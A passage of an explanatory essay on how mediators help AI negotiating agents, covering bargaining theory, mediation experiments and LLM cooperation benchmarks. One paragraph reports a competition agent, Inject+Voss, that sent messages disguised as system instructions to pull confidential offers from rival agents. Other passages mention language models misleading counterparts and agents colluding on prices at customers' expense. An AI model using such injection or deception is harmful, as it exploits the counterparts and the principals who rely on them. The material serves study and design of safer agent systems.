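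*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) covers 180,098 negotiations between agents designed by entrants in a competition. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant agents got more out of the deals they reached.

### What honest agents change

These agents are neither honest nor the careful strategists of the theorem. What a mediator can add depends on which of the two they resemble more, and on whether both sides are alike. These are the average gains in the uniform example if a mediator asks for both values and sells at the midpoint:

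| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 100% |
| Seller is honest, buyer shades by a third | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Both shade, in equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 84% |

Two honest agents reach the ideal, but they hardly need the mediator, since they could tell each other their prices and split the difference. The mediator is most useful for agents that would mislead each other but tell a neutral party the truth. Language models may be such agents. They misled their counterparts in the sealed-bid study, but Hoshino and colleagues found that they were more truthful than people with a matching system. Because the two studies set different tasks, they do not show that the same agent would mislead its counterpart and be truthful with a mediator in a sale. If it would, a mediator could recover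 up to the full 16% that strategic bargaining loses.

That gain might not last, because an honest seller facing a buyer that shades gets 0.037, about half of what it would get if both shaded. Its principal would soon want a less honest agent, and the Qwen3-8B results suggest that training for profit is enough to produce one.

A safer choice is a mediator that approves a sale only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, at the price given earlier. Each agent's best reply to an honest counterpart is then to be honest, so a principal with an honest agent has no reason to replace it. Each side gains 0.070 on average, and neither needs any skill at bluffing. If the designer is sure that both agents are honest, the midpoint rule is better because it captures all the possible gains from trade. Otherwise, the designer can accept 84% of those gains, provided the mediator knows the ranges of v and c well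 enough to set the right gap.

Agents that are too trusting also create a security problem. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes how one agent in the competition, Inject+Voss, sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction. In it, the agent asked them to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final, and promised that the other side would not see the answers. This trick, which imitates a mediator's request for confidential information, made Inject+Voss one of the best agents at claiming value. An agent that shares confidential information with a mediator therefore needs a reliable way to verify that a request comes from the mediator.

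## Two rivals who hide their strength

A reservation price affects only its owner's gain from a deal, but some other secrets also affect what the rival can expect if talks fail. Suppose two companies' agents are trying to settle a lawsuit, and one company holds documents that would help it win. The stronger this hidden evidence is, the less the other company would get in court. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, show that when rivals have this kind of secret, a mediator can make a fight less likely, provided the mediator doesn't pass on everything it learns. They write about war between states, where nobody can impose a settlement.

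### A game of strong and weak parties

Two parties divide a resource worth 100. Each has an even chance of being strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. If both accept a split, each gets its share. If either refuses, they fight, and the fight destroys 30. Parties of equal strength then get 35 each, while a strong party facing a weak one gets all 70.

If the parties knew each other's strength, they would never need to fight. Two equals could split 50–50, and a strong party could take 70 and leave a weak one 30. But a strong party that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 52.5 from fighting, the average of 35 against a strong rival and 70 against a weak one, so it refuses an equal split. The best fixed proposal offers 70 to one party and 30 to the other. It keeps the peace only if the party offered 30 is weak, which happens half the time.

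If the parties can talk, both announce their strength at the same moment, and the proposed split depends on what they announce. Two weak parties split 50–50. When one is strong and the other weak, the strong party gets 70 and the weak one 30, because a strong party that knows its rival is weak won't accept less than it could win by fighting.

Two parties that both claim to be strong would be better off splitting 50–50 than fighting, but if such pairs always settled, weak parties would lie. An honest weak party gets 50 from a weak rival and 30 from a strong one, or 40 on average. A weak party that claims to be strong gets 70 from a weak rival. It would also get 50 from a strong one if they settled, for an average of 60. To bring that average down to 40, two parties that both claim strength have to fight four times out of five, with a public lottery deciding when. Two strong parties meet a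 quarter of the time, so the overall chance of peace is 80%, the highest that any truthful equilibrium of this conversation can reach.

### What the mediator conceals

A mediator can hear both reports in private and follow a rule that it announces beforehand:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 with probability 5/8 and 50–50 with probability 3/8 |
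| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 with probability 1/2, and otherwise quits, so they fight |

A strong party that receives a 50–50 recommendation can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. Of 32 strong parties, 16 face a strong rival, and 8 of those receive the recommendation. The other 16 face a weak rival, and 6 of those receive it. Fighting would get a party 35 against a strong rival or 70 against a weak one. Across the 14 parties that receive the recommendation, that averages 50, so they have nothing to gain by refusing. If they knew the rival was weak, they would fight for the 70.

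This uncertainty also makes honesty more attractive to weak parties. An honest weak party now sometimes gets 50 from a strong rival instead of 30, while a liar sometimes gets only 50 from a weak rival instead of 70. A weak party now gets an average of 43.75 whether it lies or not, even though two parties that claim strength fight only half the time. The chance of peace rises to 87.5%.

The strong pay for part of this improvement:

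| | Direct talk | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of peace | 80% | 87.5% |
| Weak party's average payoff | 40 | 43.75 |
| Strong party's average payoff | 54 | 52.5 |
| Average total for the pair | 94 | 96.25 |

A party that signs up before learning its strength expects 48.1 with the mediator and 47 without, but one that already knows it is strong would rather talk directly. This matters for AI agents because a company usually knows how good its evidence is before it sends an agent to negotiate.

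### Why the power to enforce adds nothing

An arbitrator could impose a 62.5–37.5 split on a strong and a weak party. If the strong party learned that its rival was weak, it would rather fight for 70, but it would have no choice. The mediator can't impose a split, but its mixture of 70 and 50 gives the strong party the same 62.5 on average. The strong party accepts each recommendation willingly, and the chance of peace is 87.5% either way. Hörner and colleagues prove that the two are equally effective throughout their model, assuming that the arbitrator can't force anyone to enter arbitration.

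The mediator needs to be able to quit. If it always recommended a 50–50 split when both parties claimed to be strong, and they accepted, a weak party that lied would average 56.25, so weak parties would stop being honest. A mediator that can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talk. An arbitrator in the same position does even worse, because there is no scheme that both parties would agree to enter.

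### When direct talk is enough

With these payoffs, the mediator beats direct talk only if the chance that a party is strong lies between 40% and 57%. Above 57%, a strong party expects less than 50 from a fight, so both sides accept an equal split without any talk. Below 40%, a weak party is so likely to meet another weak party that lying is very tempting. The mediator then has to quit whenever both parties claim strength, and sometimes when only one does. It can no longer use equal splits to keep a strong party from learning that its rival is weak, so the parties can do as well by talking openly.

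When a fight destroys more of the resource, between a third and a half, mediation has a wider advantage and beats direct talk wherever an equal split alone would fail. A strong party can then try a different trick, which is to claim to be weak, accept the smaller share if its rival turns out to be strong, and attack if its rival turns out to be weak. The mediator can discourage this by sometimes recommending an unequal split to two weak parties, so that the recommendation reveals less about the rival. Once a fight destroys more than half of the resource, even a strong party facing a weak one prefers an equal split to fighting.

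These comparisons are between mediation and a short conversation. Hörner and colleagues found in simulations that a second round of talk did not help, but they say no theory rules out gains from longer exchanges. Vida and Forges's result suggests that a long enough conversation, combined with a mediator that learns nothing, might achieve much the same.

### When the secret is the cost of fighting

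Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reach the opposite conclusion for rivals who know each other's strength but hide how much a fight would cost them. In that case, a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it adds nothing to direct talks, whatever its biases.

In a version of their example, two countries dispute a resource worth 100, and the first has a 40% chance of winning all of it in a war. War costs the first country 10. It costs the second either 10 or 50, with equal odds, and only the second knows which. The first demands a share, and the second accepts or fights. Fighting is worth 60 to the second country before its costs, so it insists on keeping 50 if its cost is low but will settle for 10 if its cost is high. The first country can demand 50 and be sure of peace, or demand 90 and face a 50% chance of war. Demanding 90 gets it 60 on average,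 so it does that.

A mediator could prevent this war if it learned the second country's cost and passed it on. But a high-cost country keeps only 10 if it admits its cost and 50 if it passes for a low-cost one, so it has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to its rival. If the mediator keeps the answer to itself, the country can safely be honest, but the first country learns nothing and still demands 90.

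Concealing part of the answer doesn't help in Fey and Ramsay's model either, because each party already knows what a fight is worth to it, and learning the rival's cost doesn't change that. A party that would accept a settlement without knowing its rival's cost would still accept it after learning the cost. In the game of strong and weak parties, by contrast, a strong party accepts 50 only while it is unsure about its rival.

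Their proof uses this to replace the mediator. Both parties openly announce their costs. They then select a settlement by a joint random draw with the mediator's odds, like the coin toss that two agents can make without a third party. If either departs from that settlement, they fight. Direct talk can therefore produce every outcome that the mediator could.

Whether a mediator helps therefore depends on whether one party's secret changes what the other would get from fighting. In the lawsuit, hidden evidence changes what the other side can expect from a trial, but a company's fear of publicity doesn't, as long as it leaves the odds of winning unchanged. Reservation prices also affect only their owner, which is consistent with the finding that sealed bids can match the best mediator in the uniform trading example.

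Some historical evidence fits Fey and Ramsay's argument. They reanalysed records of 688 international disputes and found that mediators who only conveyed information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite an estimate by the political scientist Savun that mediators with plenty of independent information had a 40% chance of success, compared with about 1% for those with none. But the records only categorise disputes by what the mediators did, so they can't settle whether concealment works when the parties are hiding their strength rather than some other kind of secret.

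The condition also doesn't apply to every kind of game. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) study competing firms that report privately to a mediator, receive recommendations and then set their own prices. If the firms' secrets are their production costs, no mediator can obtain useful reports. If the secrets are how much demand each firm faces, a mediator can sometimes obtain them, even where public talk would convey nothing. The mediator rewards firms that report low demand by sometimes revealing that all the others did too. Firms that report high demand learn nothing extra, but their rivals charge higher prices. The scheme works only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

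Fey and Ramsay's proof does not cover this case, because the firms have no joint settlement that either can reject in favour of a fight. The mediator makes the firms better off, but their customers have no say in the arrangement. Dai and Merotto point to regulators' concern about software such as RealPage's, which combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents.

### The mediator in the laboratory

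Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the game of strong and weak parties on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In six of the 12 sessions, each person had an even chance of being strong, as in the example above. In the other six, the chance was one in three, low enough that the best mediator conceals nothing. That mediator always recommends 50–50 to two weak parties, recommends 70–30 to a mixed pair three-quarters of the time, and otherwise quits. In theory, the chance of peace is 87.5% in the even-chance sessions and 77.8% in the others.

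After some practice, participants played three versions of the game, with new partners and new strengths each round:

- **Direct talk:** each person sent the other a message claiming to be strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70, or walked out. They had no public lottery, so even the best direct play should have produced less peace than the mediator.
- **Computer mediator:** a program applied the best rule, which stayed on the screen throughout.
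- **Human mediator:** a third participant heard the messages and chose what to recommend. This person earned 60 points if both sides accepted, 20 if either refused, and 40 for quitting.

Half of the sessions began with direct talk and half with the computer mediator, so practice would not favour either. The results were:

| | Direct talk | Computer mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak parties that admitted it, 1/2 strong | 31% | 57% | 38% |
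| Weak parties that admitted it, 1/3 strong | 30% | 64% | 49% |
| Peace, 1/2 strong | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| Peace, 1/3 strong | 49% | 46% | 40% |

As the theory predicts, people were much more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to a rival. Strong parties mostly told the truth in all three versions, more than 80% of the time when half the parties were strong and more than 65% when a third were.

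Mediation did not make peace more likely. The small differences between direct talk and the computer mediator were not statistically significant, and both led to peace far less often than the theory predicted for mediation. The human mediators did significantly worse than direct talk. They were also reluctant to quit. When half the parties were strong, they quit on 36% of the pairs in which both sides claimed strength, while the computer's rule was to quit half the time.

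### Why more honesty did not bring more peace

Fights under the computer mediator had two main causes. Weak parties that claimed to be strong made the computer quit more often, and strong parties refused equal splits. When half the parties were strong, strong parties that had reported honestly refused more than a third of the 50–50 recommendations they received.

Casella and colleagues attribute this partly to multiple equilibria. In theory, peace reaches 87.5% only in the best equilibrium, and the same rule supports much worse ones. If every strong party expects other strong parties to refuse a 50–50 split, it expects only weak rivals to accept. A strong party would rather fight a weak rival than split evenly, so it refuses too, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling. Peace then drops to 56%, even if everyone reports honestly.

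The best equilibrium is also extremely sensitive to lies. If all reports are honest, a strong party that receives a 50–50 recommendation expects exactly 50 from fighting. If one weak party in ten claims to be strong, the rival is slightly more likely to be weak, so fighting is worth about 50.3 and every strong party does better by refusing. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying has this effect wherever the best mediator has to hide a rival's weakness from a strong party.

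People were more forgiving than this calculation suggests, since they accepted most of the equal splits. They also had little reason to play precisely. When half the parties were strong, 93% of participants lost less than 5% of their best possible payoff through their choices as strong parties, and 64% lost that little through their choices as weak parties. Their choices were far from random, but many small departures from the best choice together led to many more fights.

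Concealment can't be the whole explanation, because peace also fell short when a third of the parties were strong and the mediator concealed nothing. In that case, strong parties often claimed to be weak and then refused the split that followed. They lost nothing by doing this, because they could get 70 from a weak rival by either agreement or force.

Casella and colleagues suggest changing the rule so that honesty and acceptance are each strictly better than the alternative. In the example with even odds, the mediator could recommend 50–50 to 20% of mixed pairs and to 32% of pairs in which both parties claim strength. A weak party would then average 42 if it was honest and 41 if it lied. A strong party that received 50–50 would expect only 48.5 from fighting. Accepting would remain its best choice until more than a third of weak parties lied, as long as other strong parties reported honestly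 and accepted too. In theory, this rule lowers the rate of peace from 87.5% to 83% in return for a margin of error. But the computer read 38% of weak parties in the experiment as strong, so even that margin might have been too small. Removing concealment entirely would lower the rate of peace to 80%, which direct talk with a public lottery can also reach.

### What a test with AI agents would have to measure

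Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with AI agents. Erdogan and colleagues gave their mediator the parties' values, so their experiment can't show whether agents would confide in one. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) measures how often language models go to war in a repeated game where each agent has reason to fear the other. Early war was common, and adding a third agent raised its probability by 16.3 percentage points. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that people talking directly tend to reveal more than theory predicts, and that researchers are still studying whether language models share such habits.

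A repetition would have to compare what weak and strong agents tell a rival with what they tell a mediator. The experimenter assigns each agent's strength and can check every claim against it, so honesty is easier to score here than in price negotiations, for which Miceli-Barone and colleagues relied on a judge model. The test should count the mediator's decisions to quit separately from the agents' refusals, since the two need different remedies. It should also report the payoffs of strong and weak agents separately and include direct talk with a public lottery, which the laboratory version lacked.

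If the mediator is a language model, researchers would need to check that it quits as often as its rule requires and doesn't hint at what the other side reported. The rule fits in a three-row table, so a simple program could apply it and avoid both problems.

Agents that reason better than people might not produce more peace. Under the original rule, an agent that calculated exactly and expected even a few weak rivals to lie would refuse every equal split. In the laboratory, honest strong parties accepted nearly two-thirds of them. Researchers should therefore ask the agents how many rivals they expect to lie, and test the version of the rule that has a margin of error alongside the one that is best in theory.

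## A mediator that acts for agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

When two rivals hide their strength, a mediator that only recommends settlements can do as much as an arbitrator. In a social dilemma, advice isn't enough, because each party gains by defecting no matter what the other does. A mediator can solve this if the parties let it act in their place.

### The delegation game

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed mediators of this kind in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). The mediator announces what it will do for every combination of parties that might delegate to it. Each party then either delegates or chooses its own action, without seeing what the other has done. The mediator acts only for those who delegated.

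In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz explains the idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties each choose to cooperate or defect. In a version that later researchers used, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3.

Suppose the mediator plans to cooperate for both parties if both delegate, and to defect for a party that delegates alone. The payoffs, with the first party's listed first, are then:

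| | Second party cooperates | Second party defects | Second party delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| First party defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First party delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second party acts alone, the first gets the same by delegating as by defecting. If the second party delegates, the first gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. The first party also gets more by delegating than by cooperating, whatever the second does. A party therefore never does worse by delegating than by acting alone, and if both delegate, each gets 2, which they couldn't reach by themselves.

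This works because the mediator defects for a party that delegates alone. If it cooperated for everyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating. A party could then defect against a delegator and get 3, so both would go back to defecting. The mediator has two possible actions in each of two cases, one delegator or two, which makes four possible plans. Only the plan in the table makes cooperation through the mediator an equilibrium.

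Mutual delegation is also more stable than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the original game, but both parties would gain if they both switched to cooperation. When both delegate, no joint switch could give both of them more than 2. Tennenholtz calls this a strong mediated equilibrium. He also reports a theorem that in any two-party symmetric game, where the parties have the same options and payoffs, some mediator can reach the highest possible total payoff in a strong mediated equilibrium. If the highest total requires the two parties to do different things, the mediator can toss a coin to decide who gets the better role.

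### Why defection remains possible

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, contains a theorem that also covers games without this symmetry. It applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every party prefers. The mediator plays the better outcome if everyone delegates. If anyone stays out, it plays the equilibrium for those who did delegate. A party that stays out then faces opponents playing the equilibrium, so it can get at most its equilibrium payoff, which is less than it would get by delegating.

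The theorem still holds if the parties must first propose plans and vote on them. Each party proposes the good plan, votes only for that plan, and delegates if it wins. Otherwise, the party plays the old equilibrium. This strategy forms a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that no party can gain by changing its behaviour at any stage, including stages the game would never reach if everyone followed the strategy.

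However, universal defection is also a subgame perfect equilibrium. In the table, a party that expects the other to defect gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to switch to delegating. The mediator makes cooperation possible, but the parties still have to expect it of each other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents need very little confidence that the other will delegate, because any chance of it makes delegating the better choice. The choice takes more reasoning in other games, such as the benchmark's Trust Game, where one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. If the second player shares without delegating, the first gets 10 by investing but only 6 by delegating, because the mediator would defect on the first player's behalf. To see that delegating still makes sense, the first player has to work out that the second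 never gains by sharing without delegating.

### Mediators that learned what to do

The first tests of these mediators with AI used agents that learned by trial and error. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, started from a weakness in the usual plan, which is to use the delegators to punish those who stay out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can defect for a lone delegator without hurting that party, but in other games the punishment can hurt everyone. In one of their examples, a single diner on a booking platform refuses to let the platform choose a restaurant. A punishing mediator sends all the other diners to the restaurant that diner chose, so the lone diner probably won't get a table, but most of the others won't either.

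Under their Pareto Mediator, which doesn't punish, each party submits an action and states whether it also delegates. If fewer than two parties delegate, all the submitted actions stand. Otherwise, the mediator picks the actions that give the delegators the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the submitted actions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a party can submit "defect" and delegate. If both do this, the mediator raises each party's payoff from 1 to 2. If the other party doesn't delegate, the submitted defection stands. With two parties, delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly, but with three or more, a party may do better by not delegating. The choice of action still matters, because a party that submits "cooperate" and delegates gets 0 against a delegating defector. The mediator can't raise the cooperator's payoff without lowering the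 defector's below 3.

McAleer and colleagues compared the two designs in Cleanup, a game in which two agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Agents with a Pareto Mediator learned to delegate every time and earned much more than agents without a mediator. Agents with a punishing mediator never learned to delegate. Early in training, when one agent tried delegating, the other usually had not, and the punishment hurt both.

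Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mediator alongside the agents. Their simplest mediator learned to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated to it. A second version also had to meet two constraints: the expected reward of agents that delegate should be at least what they would get by acting for themselves, and the expected reward of agents that don't delegate should be no more than what they would get by delegating. Training gave a constraint more weight whenever the mediator violated it.

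They showed why the constraints matter by adding an option to the Prisoner's Dilemma above that lets the second agent sacrifice itself, giving the first agent 5 and the second 0. This outcome has the highest total payoff, so the simple mediator learned to choose it whenever both agents delegated. The second agent could get 1 by defecting, so it learned not to delegate, and both agents ended up with the payoffs of mutual defection.

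The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and to sacrifice the second agent the other 40%. Both agents then delegated at least 98% of the time, and their total reached about 4.35, compared with 2 for mutual defection. The highest total that the second agent would accept is 4.5, from an even mix of the two outcomes. But the learned mix is very unequal, giving the first agent about 3.2 on average and the second about 1.2. The right to refuse secured the second agent only slightly more than it would get without a mediator.

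### Language models write the plan

In these earlier studies, either the researchers or a training procedure decided what the mediator would do. Tewolde and colleagues gave the job to the agents themselves, in what they describe as the first test of mediation with language models. They used four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** the game above, with the same payoffs.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. If they differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Undercutting drives both down to $2.
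- **Trust Game:** both players get 10 if one invests and the other shares, and 4 if neither does.
- **Public Goods:** three players each keep one unit or contribute it to a pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so each contributor gets back only half of its own unit.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. All date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and used neutral labels for the actions to make the models less likely to recite a textbook answer.

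With mediation, each player first proposed a plan that set one action for the mediator to play for every delegator, depending on how many players delegated. The players then voted for as many plans as they liked, and the plan with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each player saw the winning plan and chose whether to delegate. Playing the same action for every delegator is enough for these four games, but it wouldn't work where two parties need to do different things, such as use different servers.

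Every combination of models played each game three times. The researchers compared mediation with three alternatives:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see how each new partner has recently behaved.
- **Contracts:** players sign an agreement to pay each other depending on what they do.

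These are the average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public Goods | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
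| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Mediation recovered most of the payoff they lost by defecting. When a judge model examined the agents' reasoning, the most common justifications were self-interest and equilibrium play, so the result doesn't depend on agents being kind to each other.

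Contracts have the highest average, but almost all of their lead over mediation comes from the three-player game. Across the three two-player games, mediation averages 0.77 and contracts 0.78, so these results give little reason to prefer one to the other for two agents based on total payoffs.

Public Goods is harder for a mediator because a third player can exploit the other two. If two players delegate and the mediator contributes for both, the third can keep its own unit and get 2, more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. Under a good plan, the mediator therefore contributes only if all three delegate, but this lets a single player that stays out end cooperation for everyone.

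Repetition did better than mediation in the Trust Game and almost as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two agents that will meet again may not need a third party. The average for reputation fell from 0.32 to 0.23 when the researchers also showed players how a partner's earlier partners had behaved.

The researchers also ran a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is already an equilibrium, so players only need to expect each other to cooperate. Mediation raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.71 out of a possible 5, but repetition and both kinds of reputation did at least as well. A mediator with the power to act adds most where players have a reason to defect even against a partner they trust.

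### Which models gained

All six models scored higher on average with mediation than without it in all four games. The same was true of contracts, with one possible exception. Claude averaged 0.85 points in Public Goods with contracts and 1.04 without, though the first figure is very uncertain. The researchers note that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts.

The gains from mediation were far from equal, as the averages across the four games show:

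| | No mechanism | Mediation | Mediation, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning plan was good. In some cases GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". An agent that ignores the mediator harms its partner as well as itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that delegates alone gets at most 1 when GPT-4o defects, instead of the 2 each could have had.

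If GPT-4o cooperates without using the mediator and its partner does use it, the mediator defects for the partner, who gets 3 while GPT-4o gets 0. Some of Claude's partners must have lost in a similar way, because Claude averaged 2.08 in this game, and a player can average more than 2 only if some of its partners cooperate while it defects. The mediator protects agents that use it, but an agent too confused to use it can still lose to agents that do.

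The last column comes from a calculation of what would happen if users gradually moved to better-performing models. The researchers began with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, raised the shares of models that earned more and lowered the shares of those that earned less. The column gives each model's payoff against the population that remained, where the average payoff was 1.00, which is full cooperation. The weak models became rare and the strong ones met partners that delegated, without any model learning during the process.

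Without a mechanism, the same calculation lowers the average from 0.07 to 0.02, because defectors displace the few cooperators. So competition between models reduces cooperation in the original games but increases it when delegating gives a higher payoff. With repetition, the average also rises, from 0.59 to 0.99, so mediation has almost no advantage over repetition. A mediator seems most useful for agents that meet once, or in a population where some agents are still unreliable. Someone with a weak agent can't count on the 1.00, since GPT-4o's payoff hardly improved.

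### How good the plans were

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, the models proposed plans that made mutual delegation an equilibrium 80–89% of the time, compared with the 25% that random choice would produce. The models' rate was about 22% lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and Public Goods. GPT-4o's plans were likely to fail in both of those games, Qwen's in the Traveler's Dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in Public Goods.

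Voting reduced the damage from bad plans, since one good plan was often enough. In every game except Public Goods, at least one plan won unanimous approval between 70% and 90% of the time.

A designer who already knows the game doesn't need the agents to propose plans. The right plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma fits in one sentence, and a designer could publish it and let the agents choose only whether to delegate. Because the players in the benchmark always used a plan that one of them had proposed, its results combine two problems, bad plans and failure to use good ones. A ready-made plan would remove the first problem but would not change GPT-4o's tendency to choose at random.

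The scores also measure only the players' payoffs, so they leave out the cost to customers when two sellers in the Traveler's Dilemma "cooperate" by keeping prices high.

### If the mediator doesn't know the payoffs

In the benchmark, every player's prompt listed everyone's payoffs. A mediator between real agents may not know which action counts as cooperation for each side, or whether both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

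McAleer and colleagues tested a mediator with poor information in a simulation of restaurant bookings. The platform used Yelp reviews to estimate what each diner would like, but in one version the diners' private tastes mattered more than those estimates. The Pareto Mediator still produced a higher total payoff than no mediator. It also did much better than a central planner that used the same estimates to assign every diner to a restaurant, because diners could ignore the mediator and book for themselves. The freedom to refuse therefore limits the harm a badly informed mediator can do.

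A mediator could ask the parties for their payoffs, but they might lie. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) studied mediators that collect such reports and only suggest actions. In games with many players, they found ways to compute the suggestions so that no single report has much effect on the suggestions other players receive. For some of these games, such as choosing routes through traffic, each player then has almost nothing to gain by lying or disobeying, and that gain shrinks as the number of players grows. This method offers little to two agents, because each one's report and actions strongly affect the other.

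### If the mediator can make mistakes

The mediator in these games never fails because it counts the delegators and looks up an action in a table, but a language model in the same role might fail.

Suppose that when only one party delegates, the mediator mistakenly cooperates for it one time in ten. A lone delegator facing a defector then averages 0.9 instead of 1, and the defector averages 1.2, so delegating now carries some risk. But if the other party will either delegate or defect, delegating is still better than defecting as long as the other party's chance of delegating is above one in nine. This leaves much more room for error than the game of strong and weak parties, where any lying by the weak could make the strong refuse an equal split.

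A bigger difficulty is that the mediator must be able to carry out the action. In a matrix game it only has to enter a choice, but two AI companies deciding whether to delay a release would have to give it control over the release. If a company could delegate and then release its model anyway, delegating would be another form of cheap talk.

### If delegating has a price

In all these games, delegating is free. Suppose instead that a party pays a fee of 0.2 whenever it delegates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Delegating then gains 0.8 over defecting if the other party delegates and loses 0.2 if the other defects, so it is worthwhile only if the other party is more than 20% likely to delegate. Two agents that expect each other to defect now do better by not delegating. A mediator that charges only when both delegate avoids this problem, and both parties still gain if each pays less than 1.

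How long the delegation lasts also matters. Ivanov and colleagues tested a two-round game in which cooperation gave one agent -1 and the other 4 in the first round, and gave both 2 in the second. Mutual defection gave both 0. When the agents could decide separately for each round, the agent with the first-round loss delegated about 1% of the time in that round. When they had to delegate for both rounds or neither, it delegated 99% of the time, because it gained 1 overall. A longer commitment lets a mediator balance a loss in one round against a gain in another, but an agent cannot withdraw if the mediator performs badly.

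Agents can commit to a mediator for as little as a single deal. In the simulated market of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents vote on a mediator's plan at the start, and then each side of every trade decides whether to delegate that trade to the mediator.

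## A marketplace where some agents cheat

In July 2026, Ng and Shen published a simulation of the market in which agents can delegate one trade at a time. It is a harder test than a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agents trade for 200 rounds while more and more cheats join. Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements, and mediation left the honest agents best off. But they ran each arrangement only once, and the mediator could not fail or take sides.

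### How a trade works

Eighteen agents, all running the older model DeepSeek-V3, barter three goods. Each agent makes one of the goods, losing 1 point per unit it makes, and gains 3 points for every unit it consumes of the other two. If two agents swap one unit for one unit, each gains a net 2 points. But either agent can take the other's goods without delivering its own. The cheat then gains 3 points and keeps its own unit, while the victim loses the point it took to make the unit it gave away. Agents also lose 20% of their stock every round, so they have less to trade the longer they wait for a trustworthy partner.

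In every version of the market, agents trade only with their neighbours in a network, can send private and public messages, and see a summary of their dealings with past partners. The summary gives even agents with "communication alone" some protection against a neighbour that has cheated them before.

The marketplace has no cheats for the first 50 rounds. Four join at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151, bringing the total to 16 of 34 agents. Ng and Shen programmed the cheats never to deliver.

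In the version with mediation, the agents propose plans and vote on them before trading starts, as in *CoopEval*. A plan specifies what the mediator does when both sides delegate a trade and what it does when only one side does. In each case, the options are to carry out the swap as proposed, split the difference if the two sides named different amounts, or cancel.

The safest plan is to carry out the swap if both sides delegate and cancel it if only one does. When both delegate, the goods change hands at the same moment, so neither side can cheat. When only one delegates, neither side delivers, so an honest agent facing a cheat loses the trade but keeps its goods. If the plan instead handed over a lone delegator's goods, the other side could take them and deliver nothing, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If neither side delegates, they trade directly and either can cheat. Delegating is free,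 so an agent that delegates gives up only the option to cheat.

The agents' instructions included this plan as the sample answer and called delegation their "strongest tool against defection", so the agents did not have to work the plan out themselves. The experiment therefore tests how well agents use a sensible mediator, but provides little evidence about whether they could design one.

### What mediation gained

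The scores below are the average utility of an honest agent, in points, added up over the rounds:

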